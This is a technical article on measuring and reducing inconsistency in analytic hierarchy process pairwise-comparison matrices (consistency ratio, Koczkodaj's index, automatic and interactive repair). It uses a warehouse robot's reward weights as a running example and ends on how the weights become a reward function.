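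Having no cycles is therefore a weaker requirement than consistency. Brunelli (2018) states it in *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* as the rule that a_ik must be at least 1 whenever a_ij and a_jk both are. People can break this rule even if they only choose between items and give no numbers. In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a coefficient that is 1 if a person's choices contain no cycles and falls towards 0 as the number of cycles grows. Four metrics can form at most two cycles of three, so the faulty matrix, which has one, scores 0.5. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer to see labels on maps, uses this coefficient and lists incompetence, changes in attention, and items that are too alike as causes of cycles.

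### From the eigenvalue to the consistency ratio

Counting cycles ignores the sizes of the answers. Saaty's measure takes them into account through the gap between the eigenvalue λ_max and the number of metrics, n. To see why only a consistent matrix has no gap, compare each judgement with the ratio of the weights that came out of the calculation:

e_ij = a_ij × w_j/w_i

If a judgement agrees exactly with the weights, e_ij is 1, and if the judgement is twice as large as the weights imply, e_ij is 2. Dividing row i of the equation Aw = λ_max w by w_i gives

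e_i1 + e_i2 + … + e_in = λ_max

so the values of e in each row add up to λ_max, and those in the whole matrix add up to nλ_max. The n values on the diagonal are all 1. The others form pairs, because e_ji is 1/e_ij, and the sum of each pair is

e + 1/e = 2 + (e − 1)²/e

This is never less than 2. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the whole matrix adds up to at least n + n(n − 1) = n², and λ_max is at least n. It equals n only if every e is 1, which means every judgement matches the weights and the matrix is consistent.

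Saaty's consistency index divides the excess by n − 1:

CI = (λ_max − n)/(n − 1)

By the same algebra, CI is the average of e_ij − 1 over all off-diagonal entries. For the faulty matrix, λ_max is about 5.087, so CI is about 1.087/3, or 0.362.

A CI of 0.362 is hard to interpret on its own, so Saaty compared a matrix's CI with that of matrices filled at random. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston and Csató, 2021) describes the simulation. Each entry above the diagonal is drawn with equal probability from the 17 values on Saaty's scale (the numbers 1 to 9 and the fractions 1/2 to 1/9). The inverses are filled in below the diagonal, CI is calculated, and the process is repeated for many matrices. The average CI is the random index, RI, and a matrix's consistency ratio is CR = CI/RI.

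Published values of RI differ slightly because researchers used different simulation methods and different numbers of matrices. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, base theirs on 500 matrices. For four metrics, Ágoston and Csató give 0.884, while Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, give the older value of 0.90. The choice hardly changes CR here, which is 0.40 with the older value and 0.41 with the newer one. RI rises with the number of metrics, from 0.58 for three to 1.49 for ten in the older table.

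One wrong answer in six has made the matrix 40% as inconsistent as an average random matrix. The usual limit is 10%, so the designer should look for a mistake.

### Finding the wrong judgement

The four metrics form four triads. In each, the designer can multiply two judgements and compare the product with the third:

| Triad | Product of two judgements | Direct judgement | Off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
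| S, T, E | S/T × T/E = 4 | S/E = 4 | 1 |
| S, E, M | S/E × E/M = 8 | S/M = 8 | 1 |
| S, T, M | S/T × T/M = 1/2 | S/M = 8 | 16 |
| T, E, M | T/E × E/M = 4 | T/M = 1/4 | 16 |

The two failing triads have only T/M in common. Each of the other five judgements belongs to at least one consistent triad, so T/M is the most likely to be wrong. The factor of 16 suggests that it was entered as its inverse, because swapping 4 and 1/4 changes an entry by a factor of exactly 4².

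The triads also determine most of the eigenvalue. For a matrix of four metrics, the equation that Obata and Shiraishi give is

λ⁴ − 4λ³ − Cλ + det A = 0

where each triad that is off by a factor k adds k + 1/k − 2 to C. The two failing triads add 14.06 each. The determinant, det A, is zero because the safety row is exactly four times the energy row. This leaves λ³ − 4λ² = 28.125, whose solution is 5.087.

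Comparing each judgement with the ratio of the computed weights leads to the same suspect:

| Judgement | Designer's answer | Ratio of eigenvector weights | Off by a factor of | Ratio of geometric-mean weights | Off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/T | 2 | 3.78 | 1.9 | 4 | 2 |
| S/E | 4 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 4 | 1 |
| S/M | 8 | 3.13 | 2.6 | 4 | 2 |
| T/E | 2 | 1.06 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 |
| T/M | 1/4 | 0.83 | 3.3 | 1 | 4 |
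| E/M | 2 | 0.78 | 2.6 | 1 | 2 |

T/M is the worst entry under both methods, but it stands out less than in the triads. The wrong answer has shifted the weights towards itself, so several correct answers look wrong too.

Neither comparison proves that T/M is the mistake. If the designer meant T/M to be 1/4, changing S/M to 1/2 and E/M to 1/8 would make the matrix consistent, and smoothness would be the most important metric. One mistake is more likely than two that happen to agree, but only the designer can confirm that T/M is wrong.

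With three metrics there is only one triad, so an inconsistency can't be traced to a single judgement. Suppose the designer had compared only throughput (T), energy (E) and smoothness (M), with T/E = 2, E/M = 2 and T/M = 1/4. Changing T/M to 4 would make the matrix consistent, but so would changing T/E to 1/8 or E/M to 1/8. Comparing the judgements with the ratios of the calculated weights doesn't help, because all three differ by the same factor of 2.5. A fourth metric puts every judgement in two triads, and each further metric adds one more.

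### Is 0.1 the right limit?

According to Obata and Shiraishi, Saaty first proposed accepting a matrix if its CI was at most 0.1, a figure with no theoretical basis, and later applied the same figure to CR. Saaty defended it by arguing that people need some inconsistency to learn and change their minds, but that it should matter about ten times less than consistency. This supports a low limit, but doesn't explain why it should be a tenth of the average CI for random matrices. In 1994 Saaty lowered the limit to 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four, and kept 0.10 for larger matrices.

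The limit of 0.1 can miss serious mistakes. Suppose the designer had entered T/M as 1 instead of 4, calling the two metrics equally important. The equation above then gives a CR of 0.092, so the matrix passes at 0.1 even though throughput has lost a quarter of its intended weight under the geometric-mean method. It would fail at 0.08. In general, a four-metric matrix with one wrong entry passes at 0.1 if that entry is off by a factor of about 4.2 or less.

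Even larger mistakes can go undetected in larger matrices, because CI is an average. If the designer had compared nine metrics, with T/M reversed and every other answer consistent, CR would be only 0.085. Ishizaka and Siraj give an example with five items and a CR of 0.07. The person judges *b* twice as important as *a*, and *b* equal to *e*, but *a* four times as important as *e*. The first two answers imply that *a* is half as important as *e*, so the third is eight times the implied ratio. The weights also rank *a* slightly above *b*, although the person judged *b* more important, and removing *e* reverses that order.

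The limit can also be too strict. If three metrics are almost equally important, a designer might produce a cycle in which each metric scores 2 against the next. CR would be 0.43, slightly worse than for the reversed T/M, although the resulting weights of one third each might be exactly right. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) simulated matrices meant to resemble human answers. Only 28% of those with four items passed the CR test, while 75% passed a test for reversed preferences. The simulated answers may have been too careless, though, since real people pass the CR test more often.

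Brunelli objects to any sharp limit because "too inconsistent" is a matter of degree. The designer can treat a value above 0.1 as a warning and still check the most inconsistent triad in a matrix that passes.

### Other measures of inconsistency

Brunelli's survey covers 16 indices, which differ mainly in how they combine triads. When there are only three items, and so a single triad, almost every index ranks triads by the factor k used above. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) reports a proof that this is the only natural ranking of triads.

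The geometric consistency index, GCI, belongs with the geometric-mean method. It adds up the squared logarithms of the disagreements between judgements and weights, taking each pair once:

GCI = 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)) × Σ (log e_ij)²

The divisor, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, is the number of judgements beyond the n − 1 needed to fix the weights. In the statistical model behind the geometric-mean method, GCI therefore estimates the variance of the designer's errors. The faulty matrix has a GCI of 1.28. The approximate limit for four metrics is 0.35, which corresponds to a CR of 0.1. The square root of 1.28 is 1.13, so a typical answer is off by a factor of about 3. The reversed judgement accounts for half of the sum. GCI is easier to interpret than CR because it can be converted into a typical error, but it is still an average and can hide a single bad answer in a large matrix.

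Waldemar Koczkodaj's index, K, uses only the worst triad. If that triad is off by a factor of k,

K = 1 − 1/k

which is 0.94 for the faulty matrix. It would still be 0.94 in the nine-metric matrix that passes the CR test, and the calculation identifies the triad responsible. Its weakness, as *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out, is that changes elsewhere in the matrix have no effect. A matrix with one bad triad gets the same score as a matrix in which every triad is equally bad.

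*On Saaty's and Koczkodaj's inconsistencies of pairwise comparison matrices* (Bozóki and Rapcsák, 2008) gives a one-to-one correspondence between K and CR for three items, so their limits can be compared. Koczkodaj's proposed K limit of 1/3, mentioned in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2015), allows a triad to be off by a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to a CR of only 0.016. The CR limit of 0.1 allows a factor of almost 2.8. The stricter K limit can reject judgements that are inconsistent only because the scale has a maximum. For example, judgements of 3 and 5 imply a third judgement of 15, but if the scale stops at 9, entering 9 gives a K of 0.4, which fails, and a CR of only 0.025, which passes.

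Rutka and Smarzewski (2026), in *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, calculate how often random answers would pass such a test. If the three judgements in a triad are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 9, their formula gives a 12% chance of meeting Koczkodaj's limit and a 32% chance of meeting the equivalent of a CR of 0.1. These percentages are only a rough guide, because Saaty's scale uses different values. Still, a pass with three metrics is weak evidence that anyone thought about the answers. Perfect consistency is much harder to reach by luck with four metrics. Obata and Shiraishi note that only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible four-metric matrices on Saaty's scale are consistent.

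Many of the other indices come without a limit. *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) notes that different indices often give different verdicts. When Brunelli compared them on simulated matrices of six items, many ranked the matrices similarly and a few did not. Brunelli suggests a prudent analyst might use two dissimilar indices. CR and K are a reasonable pair, since CR reflects all the answers and K finds the worst conflict.

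### How inconsistent are people?

The largest difference in the experiments is between judgements of fact and judgements of preference. In *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues asked 227 students in Budapest to compare the sizes of countries on an imaginary map, and to compare summer houses by how much they liked them. Each student saw four, six or eight countries and the same number of houses.

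| | 4 items | 6 items | 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, average CR | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.126 |
| Countries, average CR | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Houses, average K | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Countries, average K | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Some of the gap may come from the answer format, because students could call one country 1.3 times as large as another but were given Saaty's scale for the houses. Judging how much safety matters is still more like judging houses than judging areas, so a reward designer should expect a CR around the limit even after an honest effort. A K of 0.88 means the worst triad is off by a factor of about 8. The order of the questions made no difference.

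In *On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, Mazurek and Perzina (2017) asked people who already knew the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to compare three to seven items. Only 3% of the resulting matrices were fully consistent, and 36% had a consistency ratio (CR) above 0.10. The number of items did not affect CR, whereas Bozóki and colleagues found that CR rose with matrix size.

*The effect of trial repetition and problem size* (Bureš, Ponce and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest experiment to setting a reward, because its participants judged the importance of criteria. The analysis covered 107 students who compared criteria for choosing a car, such as price and fuel consumption. They worked through sets of three to ten criteria, and repeated the whole series three times. Before the second round, the researchers explained inconsistency and asked the students to minimise it. CR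 then fell for the set of three criteria, but for the set of ten it was higher in the third round than in the first. Fatigue is a plausible reason, since each student made 492 comparisons in total. A designer who fills in one matrix has far fewer to make, but the result is still a reason to keep the list of metrics short.

### Consistent and wrong

Bozóki and colleagues call low inconsistency a necessary condition for getting the right weights, but it is not a sufficient one. Suppose the robot's designer misreads the form and enters all six judgements backwards, so that S/T becomes 1/2, S/M becomes 1/8, and so on. The CR check would catch a single reversed judgement, but with all six reversed, every triad is still consistent, so CR is 0. Smoothness now has a weight of 8/15 and safety 1/15.

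A more likely mistake affects every judgement about one metric. The designer might have the wrong range in mind for the safety score. If this halves each judgement about safety, they become S/T = 1, S/E = 2 and S/M = 4. They are still consistent with the other three judgements, because both sides of equations such as S/E = S/T × T/E have halved. The weight of safety falls from 0.53 to 0.36, but no consistency index can reveal the error, because these indices measure only whether the judgements agree with one another.

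A designer who judges only S/T, T/E and E/M, then multiplies to fill in the other ratios, will also get a perfect CR of 0, whatever the first three answers were. The extra questions provide a check only if the designer judges each one separately.

Combining several people's answers can also hide errors. Suppose two people both answer 2 for S/T and 2 for T/E, which implies 4 for S/E, but one answers 8 for S/E and the other 2. Each is inconsistent by a factor of 2, in opposite directions. The geometric mean of 8 and 2 is 4, so the combined matrix is perfectly consistent. For this reason, Brunelli warns against treating low inconsistency in a group's matrix as a guarantee of reliability. It is safer to calculate CR for each person before combining their answers.

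Finally, a person whose judgements are consistent today may give different answers next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) presented people with the same moral scenarios repeatedly. Most gave the same response more than 90% of the time, but only 5 of 52 did so every time, and on the controversial scenarios some gave the same response as little as 50% of the time. The study tested choices between options rather than ratios of importance, but judgements of safety against throughput may be just as unstable. The designer can test this by filling in the matrix again on another day, without looking at the old answers, and comparing the two sets of weights.

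## How are inconsistencies reduced, and are the new weights better?

*A gradient method for inconsistency reduction of pairwise comparisons matrices* (Magnot, Mazurek and Čerňanová, 2021) describes two options when a matrix is too inconsistent. The analyst can ask the person who made the judgements to change some of them, or can compute a matrix that is consistent enough and as close as possible to the original. Both lower the consistency ratio (CR), but a lower CR doesn't always come with better weights. For example, one well-known repair formula can bring CR arbitrarily close to zero without changing the weights.

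### Asking the designer again

The first option is a loop. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction*, used this version:

1. Compute the weights and CR. If CR is below 0.1, stop.
2. For each judgement, calculate the factor by which it differs from the ratio of the weights.
3. Show the person the judgement with the largest factor and ask whether to change it. If the person declines, go on to the next largest.
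4. After a change, return to step 1. If the person declines every change, stop.

For the warehouse robot, CR starts at 0.40, and the loop identifies the judgement of throughput against smoothness (T/M), which is 1/4. The designer immediately sees that it is reversed. Suppose the designer changes it to 2, rather than the 4 originally intended. CR then falls to about 0.02, and the loop ends after one round. The geometric-mean weights are now 0.550 for safety, 0.231 for throughput, 0.137 for energy and 0.082 for smoothness. Their total distance from the intended weights has fallen from about 0.25 to 0.07.

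Many other answers would also have ended the loop. *Consistency stability intervals for a judgement in AHP decision support systems* proposes calculating the range within which one judgement can change before inconsistency passes a fixed limit. With the geometric consistency index (GCI) and its limit of 0.35, the range for T/M runs from about 0.94 to 17, so any whole number from 1 to 9 would pass. Throughput would get twice the weight of smoothness with an answer of 1, and six times the weight with an answer of 9. The limit only determines when the questions stop, so the designer still has to choose the answer carefully.

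Step 2 can also pick the wrong judgement, because a bad judgement shifts the weights towards agreeing with it. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz, 2013) instead looks for the smallest number of judgements that would have to change. Its program gives each judgement a variable that is 1 if the judgement changes and 0 if it doesn't, and minimises the sum of these variables while keeping CR within the limit. For the robot, only one judgement has to change, and it must be T/M, because changing any other single judgement leaves at least one triad off by a factor of 16. If several sets of judgements tie for smallest, the program can list them all.

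If only a few answers are inconsistent, they suggest a lapse of attention or a typing error, so Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz recommend asking the person those questions again. If the person stands by the old answers, or the new ones are still inconsistent, they recommend repeating the whole questionnaire. This rule is stricter than Antoniades and Ishizaka's, which lets a person keep an inconsistent matrix.

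### Repairing the matrix by formula

The second option needs no further answers. Xu and Wei (1999), in *A consistency improving method in the analytic hierarchy process*, replace every judgement by a mixture of itself and the ratio of the current weights:

new a_ij = a_ij^p × (w_i/w_j)^(1 − p)

The number p lies between 0 and 1, and values near 1 change the judgements least. With p = 0.5, each new judgement is the geometric mean of the old one and the ratio. The program repeats the step until CR is below 0.1. Xu and Wei prove that each step lowers CR and that the procedure converges.

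The formula works because CR is a convex function of the logarithms of the judgements, a fact that Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz use. A matrix part of the way between two others, measured in logarithms, therefore has a CR no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their CRs. The formula moves the matrix part of the way towards the table of ratios w_i/w_j, which is perfectly consistent and has a CR of 0. So the new CR is at most p times the old one, and with p = 0.5 it at least halves at every step.

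For the robot's faulty matrix, with p = 0.5 and geometric-mean weights, one step lowers CR from 0.40 to about 0.09. This passes the 0.1 limit, but not Saaty's stricter limit of 0.08 for four items. T/M moves only from 1/4 to 1/2, so smoothness is still judged more important than throughput. Four correct judgements also change: S/T goes from 2 to 2.83, S/M from 8 to 5.66, and T/E and E/M from 2 to 1.41. Only S/E keeps its value. The weights are unchanged, at 0.571 for safety and 0.143 for each of the others.

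### Why the weights do not move

The weights stay the same in every such case. To see why, write l_ij for the logarithm of a_ij, and m_i for the average of these logarithms in row i. Under the geometric-mean method, log w_i is m_i plus a constant that is the same for every metric, so the logarithm of w_i/w_j is m_i − m_j. In logarithms, the formula becomes

new l_ij = p × l_ij + (1 − p) × (m_i − m_j)

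Now average over all the entries in row i. The first term averages to p × m_i. The second averages to (1 − p) × (m_i − m̄), where m̄ is the average of all the row averages. Since a_ji is 1/a_ij, its logarithm is −l_ij, so the logarithms in the whole matrix cancel and m̄ is 0. The new row average is therefore

p × m_i + (1 − p) × m_i = m_i

The row averages determine the weights, so the weights can't change, whatever p is and however often the program repeats the step. For example, the entries in the throughput row multiply to ½ × 1 × 2 × ¼ = ¼ before the repair and to 0.354 × 1 × 1.414 × ½ = ¼ after it.

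| | CR | Safety | Throughput | Energy | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended judgements | 0 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| T/M = 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Designer changes T/M to 2 | 0.02 | 0.550 | 0.231 | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| Formula, one step | 0.09 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Formula, two steps | 0.02 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

After a second step, the repaired matrix has the same CR as the one the designer revised, because each has two triads that are off by a factor of 2. CR therefore does not show that one set of weights is close to what the designer intended while the other is as wrong as it was at the start.

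The proof applies only to geometric-mean weights. Eigenvector weights can change, but in this example they hardly do. One step with p = 0.5 changes them from 0.545, 0.144, 0.136 and 0.174 to 0.550, 0.146, 0.137 and 0.167, so smoothness still outweighs throughput.

Another version uses ordinary averages instead of geometric ones. Xu and Da (2002) show that both converge and that the geometric version is simpler. The ordinary average also breaks the reciprocal rule, as it does when a team averages its answers.

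### Changing fewer judgements

Since the robot's other five judgements agree with one another, it makes more sense to change only the one that disagrees. Repairs that concentrate on the worst judgements do roughly this. *A New Method for Consistency Correction of Judgment Matrix in AHP* (Zhang, Wei and Yu, 2017) tests two such repairs on a matrix of eight items. One of them brought the matrix below the usual limit for inconsistency by changing a 6 to 1.4755, while leaving most judgements almost as they were.

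*Reducing inconsistency measured by the geometric consistency index* (Aguarón, Escobar and Moreno-Jiménez, 2021) presents a procedure designed for geometric-mean weights. It makes small changes to the judgements whose adjustment reduces GCI most, and keeps both the judgements and the weights close to their original values. GCI falls fastest when the judgement with the largest disagreement is changed. For the robot, that judgement is T/M.

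Changing only T/M until GCI reached its limit of 0.35 would bring T/M to about 0.94, giving throughput a weight of 0.196 and smoothness 0.101. This is a real improvement on the formula, although T/M would still be very slightly backwards. T/M would have changed by a factor of almost 4, so a rule that permits only slight changes could not make this repair by adjusting T/M alone. Staying close to the first weights is a good aim when they are nearly right, which was not the case here.

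The same group later built software that lets the user leave the repair to the program, set conditions beforehand or take part throughout (*A Decision Support System for Improving the Inconsistency in AHP*, Escobar, Aguarón and colleagues, 2023). The conditions include keeping changed values within an interval and changing as few judgements as possible. A reward designer could use such conditions to protect the judgements that matter most, for instance by preventing the program from changing any comparison that involves safety.

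### Repairs that stay on the scale

Most formulas produce numbers like 1.41 or 2.83, which a designer can't easily compare with an opinion. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches only the 17 values on Saaty's scale. It is a program that helps people choose products or hotels from online reviews. A language model proposes criteria and compares them, and the user can then drag bars to change the weights. The program turns the desired weights into a matrix of ratios, moves each ratio to a value on the scale, and looks for a nearby matrix with a CR of at most 0.1. It measures nearness by squared differences of logarithms, and begins with the judgements that affect CR most.

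To test the repair, Wu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.2 produce comparison matrices for 20 decisions on subjects such as travel, health and finance. Of the 117 matrices, 67 met the CR threshold of 0.1. After the repair, all of them did, and the average CR fell from 0.105 to 0.007. Wu and colleagues conclude that the repaired matrices stay similar to the original judgements, but they give no figure for how much the judgements or weights changed.

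The very low CR is a reason for doubt. A minimal repair would leave the 67 matrices that had already passed unchanged and bring many of the others just under 0.1. No repaired matrix had a CR above 0.037, so the program must have changed some of those 67 too. It may have replaced the model's judgements with rounded ratios of its weights, which would lower CR without correcting anything, as explained above.

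Scale values are still easier to inspect. If a program changed only T/M in the robot's matrix, the nearest scale value that brings the CR below 0.1 would be 1. The designer would see that this makes throughput and smoothness equally important, and could reject it. A value of 0.94 means nearly the same thing but is harder to recognise as an opinion.

CritLens also lets people reduce inconsistencies themselves. It draws each criterion as several points, one for each other criterion it can be compared with, and the points lie far apart when the judgements conflict. In a trial with Paris hotels, an expert in decision methods used this view to find a conflict about cancellation terms and lowered CR from 0.183 to 0.080 in three adjustments. Eight students rated the view 3.9 out of 5 on average. Those who knew the AHP liked it, while those with less background found it abstract.

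### Catching a contradiction as it is entered

Because CR can miss serious contradictions, Ishizaka and Siraj want to stop them before the matrix is complete. With n metrics, n − 1 answers contain new information, and these imply what the rest should be. For each remaining answer, the program multiplies a chain of earlier answers to predict its value, and flags the answer if it is too far from the prediction.

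Suppose the robot's designer begins with S/T = 2, S/E = 4 and S/M = 8. These three answers are independent. The next answer, T/E = 2, matches the value they imply. Then the designer enters T/M as 1/4, but the earlier answers imply 4. The program offers to either change T/M to 4 or keep 1/4 and change an earlier answer, for example S/M from 8 to 1/2. The second option would make smoothness twice as important as safety, and a designer who saw that would very likely notice the slip. The program explains the conflict while the question is fresh in the designer's mind and before they work on the remaining judgement.

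To set a tolerance for how far an answer may differ from its predicted value, Ishizaka and Siraj simulated matrices of three to nine items. They drew the independent answers at random, let the others differ from their predicted values by up to a set percentage, and recorded CR. They recommended the percentage at which three quarters of the matrices stayed below 0.1, so a quarter can still fail the CR test. This tolerance is 59.3% for four items and falls to 55.3% for nine.

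The tolerance has two other weaknesses. It applies to the number as entered, so an answer of 4 with a prediction of 2 passes, but the same opinions expressed in reverse, as an answer of 1/4 with a prediction of 1/2, do not. An answer of 2 also allows predictions as low as 0.81, and any prediction below 1 reverses the preference. Ishizaka and Siraj suggest a maximum tolerance of 50% for such answers and leave the wider problem of reversed preferences to further work. The method therefore makes wrong orders less likely by removing strong local contradictions, but it does not rule them out. Ishizaka and Siraj tested it only by simulation, so it is unknown how people would respond to the interruptions.

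### Do the new weights represent people better?

Experiments give little support for removing inconsistencies automatically. In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares (2009) had graduate students compare cars, then used a program to remove the contradictions from their judgements. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* reports that most of the 18 students did not think the new ranking represented their preferences better. Linares concludes that removing contradictions may not be worth the effort.

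That left open whether people would do better by making the changes themselves. In *Are inconsistent decision better?*, Ishizaka and Antoniades had 62 people go through the revision loop. Each person compared five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, which is a matter of preference, and judged how close five cities are to Portsmouth, which has a correct answer. The researchers computed weights from the original answers, the automatically repaired answers, and the answers each person had revised.

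The loop always worked in the narrow sense. All 39 people who revised their travel judgements became more consistent, and so did all 34 who revised their distances. These people then chose the result that represented them best, without knowing how the researchers had calculated each one:

| Preferred result | Travel | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 12 | 12 |
| Automatic repair | 14 | 4 |
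| Own revisions | 13 | 18 |

For travel, the choices were close to what chance would produce. For distances, people clearly disliked the automatic repair, but the difference between the other two options was not statistically significant.

Because the true distances are known, the weights can be checked against them, which is not possible with preferences. On average, the weights from automatic repair were furthest from the truth, and the original and revised weights were nearly the same. Southampton, the closest city, should have had a weight of 0.471. It got 0.423 from the original answers, 0.419 after people's own revisions and 0.338 after automatic repair. Ishizaka and Antoniades conclude that the effort to reduce inconsistency by the interactive method is questionable.

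In an earlier report on the first 31 participants, Antoniades and Ishizaka found the original distance weights closest to the truth for 20 people, the revised weights for 9 and the automatic ones for 2. This comparison seems biased against revision, because 13 of the 31 passed the CR test at once and revised nothing, so their original and revised weights were identical. If all 13 were counted as successes for the original weights, then among the other 18 people the original weights were closest for 7, the revised for 9 and the automatic for 2. The gap between 7 and 9 is too small to show whether revision helped or hurt.

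Methods for computing weights already average over direct and indirect judgements, so small errors partly cancel and revising them makes little difference. A reversed judgement is a much larger error, and correcting it removed more than two thirds of the distance between the robot's weights and the intended ones. For a reward designer, the loop is probably most useful for finding errors like this, and much less useful for refining a matrix whose worst judgement is only slightly inconsistent with the others.

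### Should software change an answer without asking?

It makes sense to let a program revise the judgements when the designer is unavailable or there are too many matrices for anyone to review. Asking the designer again also can't help when the inconsistency comes from the scale's upper limit of 9, because the questionnaire allows no higher answer. A program that replaced the 9 with the larger ratio implied by the other answers would represent the designer's opinion more accurately. Most judgements are also uncertain enough that small changes may do no harm.

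Ishizaka and Siraj warn that automatic methods need care because the person has no say in the adjustments. The adjustments also depend on technical choices that the person never made, such as the choice of inconsistency index. Magnot and colleagues repaired matrices by moving the judgements in whichever direction lowered an index fastest. They compared indices that average over all triads with one that uses only the worst triad, and found that different indices lead to different repairs.

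Automatic repair also makes the judgements harder for a colleague to check. The colleague sees numbers that nobody gave and a CR that no longer reflects how carefully the designer answered. In the robot's case, the low CR would hide the only warning that throughput had lost nearly half its weight.

If the person judging can answer again, it is better for software to find the suspicious judgements and suggest values, and for the person to decide. This takes little of the person's time, since the search for the fewest changes usually leaves only a few questions. A language model acting as the judge can also be asked again. He and colleagues' program could have had the model repeat its comparisons before adjusting any entries, instead of afterwards. If automatic repair is unavoidable, keeping the original matrix and comparing the two sets of weights would at least show whether the repair changed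 them.

### Thinking again or complying

Asking people to revise inconsistent answers helps only if they reconsider their judgements. Ishizaka and Siraj worry that pressure from the software may lead people to change an answer and end up with a ranking they do not want, particularly when the conflict is not explained to them. A designer can easily lower the CR without reconsidering anything, either by moving each highlighted answer towards its suggested value or by entering 1 for every pair, which gives a CR of 0 and equal weights.

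The loop lowered inconsistency every time, but this doesn't show that the new weights are better, because moving the worst judgement towards the others will lower CR whether or not the person has reconsidered it. The students studied by Bureš and colleagues, who became less consistent with ten criteria, had a harder task because the researchers did not point them to particular answers, although they could edit the whole matrix before submitting it. This suggests that much of the loop's success in lowering inconsistency comes from showing people which answer to change.

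The distance task provides some indirect evidence of compliance. If people had used the second look to recall the map better, their revised weights should have been noticeably closer to the true distances, but on average they were barely closer. However, participants could decline any change, and more of them preferred their revised distances than preferred their original ones. They may have thought again but known no more than before. A clearer test would highlight a randomly chosen judgement for some participants, to measure how often people change an answer merely because a program has questioned it.

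Until someone runs such a test, a designer can make compliance less likely by answering the question again before seeing a suggested value and writing down the reason for any change. Having entered the judgement backwards is a good reason to change T/M from 1/4 to 4, but a designer who changes it to 1 only because 1 is the first value to pass does not have one.

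## How do the weights become a reward function?

The warehouse robot's designer has four weights: 0.533 for safety, 0.267 for throughput, 0.133 for energy and 0.067 for smoothness. A reward function also needs a rule for turning each weight into a reward. The robot could receive a metric's full weight whenever an action does well on that metric, or the weight multiplied by a score for how well it is doing. Both rules can change how much a metric counts even though the weights stay the same.

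### Rewards for positive outcomes

*Technique for Configuring a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a patent application from Ericsson (Terra, Inam and colleagues, 2024), describes a method in which a user states pairwise importance values for several performance metrics and a computer derives a reward for each metric from them. The agent receives that reward when an action yields a positive outcome in the metric. This is useful to telecommunications companies because, as Ericsson explains elsewhere, an agent can optimise a mobile network only after someone has converted the network's performance indicators into a reward value.

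If the AHP weights serve as the rewards, the rule is

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where z_i is 1 if the action had a positive outcome in metric i, and 0 if it did not.

The designer needs only a threshold for each metric, and people often have thresholds already. A draft from 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks, gives examples such as a call drop rate below 1%. But the reward doesn't depend on by how much a metric meets or misses its threshold, so a network that drops 1.1% of calls gets the same reward for that metric as one that drops 10%.

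### Metrics that pay more often

Suppose the robot completes a delivery every ten steps and moves smoothly at every step. Over those ten steps, it receives 0.267 once for throughput and 0.067 ten times for smoothness, so smoothness adds up to 0.667. The designer judged smoothness a quarter as important as throughput, but it contributes 2.5 times as much reward. Discounting makes the imbalance worse because the delivery comes last. With γ = 0.9, the delivery adds 0.103 to the return and the smooth steps add 0.434, which is 4.2 times as much.

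Training responds only to differences between policies, so a large total does no harm by itself. If the robot moved smoothly whatever it did, every policy would earn the same 0.667 for smoothness, and the choice between them would not change. A problem arises when the robot has to give up some reward to deliver. A robot that stands still is safe, saves energy and makes no abrupt movements, so it earns 0.733 at every step. A delivery adds 0.267, the same as the reward for saving energy on two steps. If driving makes the robot lose the energy reward on three steps out of ten, it earns more by never delivering anything.

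The designer can correct this by dividing each weight by the number of times the metric could be rewarded in a fixed period. With a period of ten steps, the reward is 0.0067 per step for smoothness and still 0.267 for a delivery, so the ratio of their totals over the period is 4 again. The number of times should be based on what a good robot could achieve, not on what the current one does. Otherwise the reward per delivery would halve whenever the robot learned to deliver twice as often, and the improvement would not increase its total reward.

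### Scores need a range

The alternative is a weighted sum of scores, r = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. *BRAIN* (2026) uses it to divide a mobile network's capacity among three kinds of traffic. Its reward rises with the data rate for broadband users and with successful transmissions from simple connected devices, and falls as data queues up for users who need fast responses.

These quantities have different units, so the designer has to normalise them first. The usual formula is

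x_i = (m_i − worst_i)/(best_i − worst_i)

where m_i is the measurement. The score is 0 at the worst value and 1 at the best, and the formula also works for metrics on which lower measurements are better. Measuring throughput in parcels per hour removes the frequency problem, because the rate has a value at every step. However, the designer now has to choose the worst and best values, and this choice can decide which policy wins.

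Take two policies that are equally safe:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels per hour | 90 | 50 |
| Energy score | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smoothness score | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reward without safety, throughput range 0–100 | 0.313 | 0.267 |
| Reward without safety, throughput range 0–300 | 0.153 | 0.178 |

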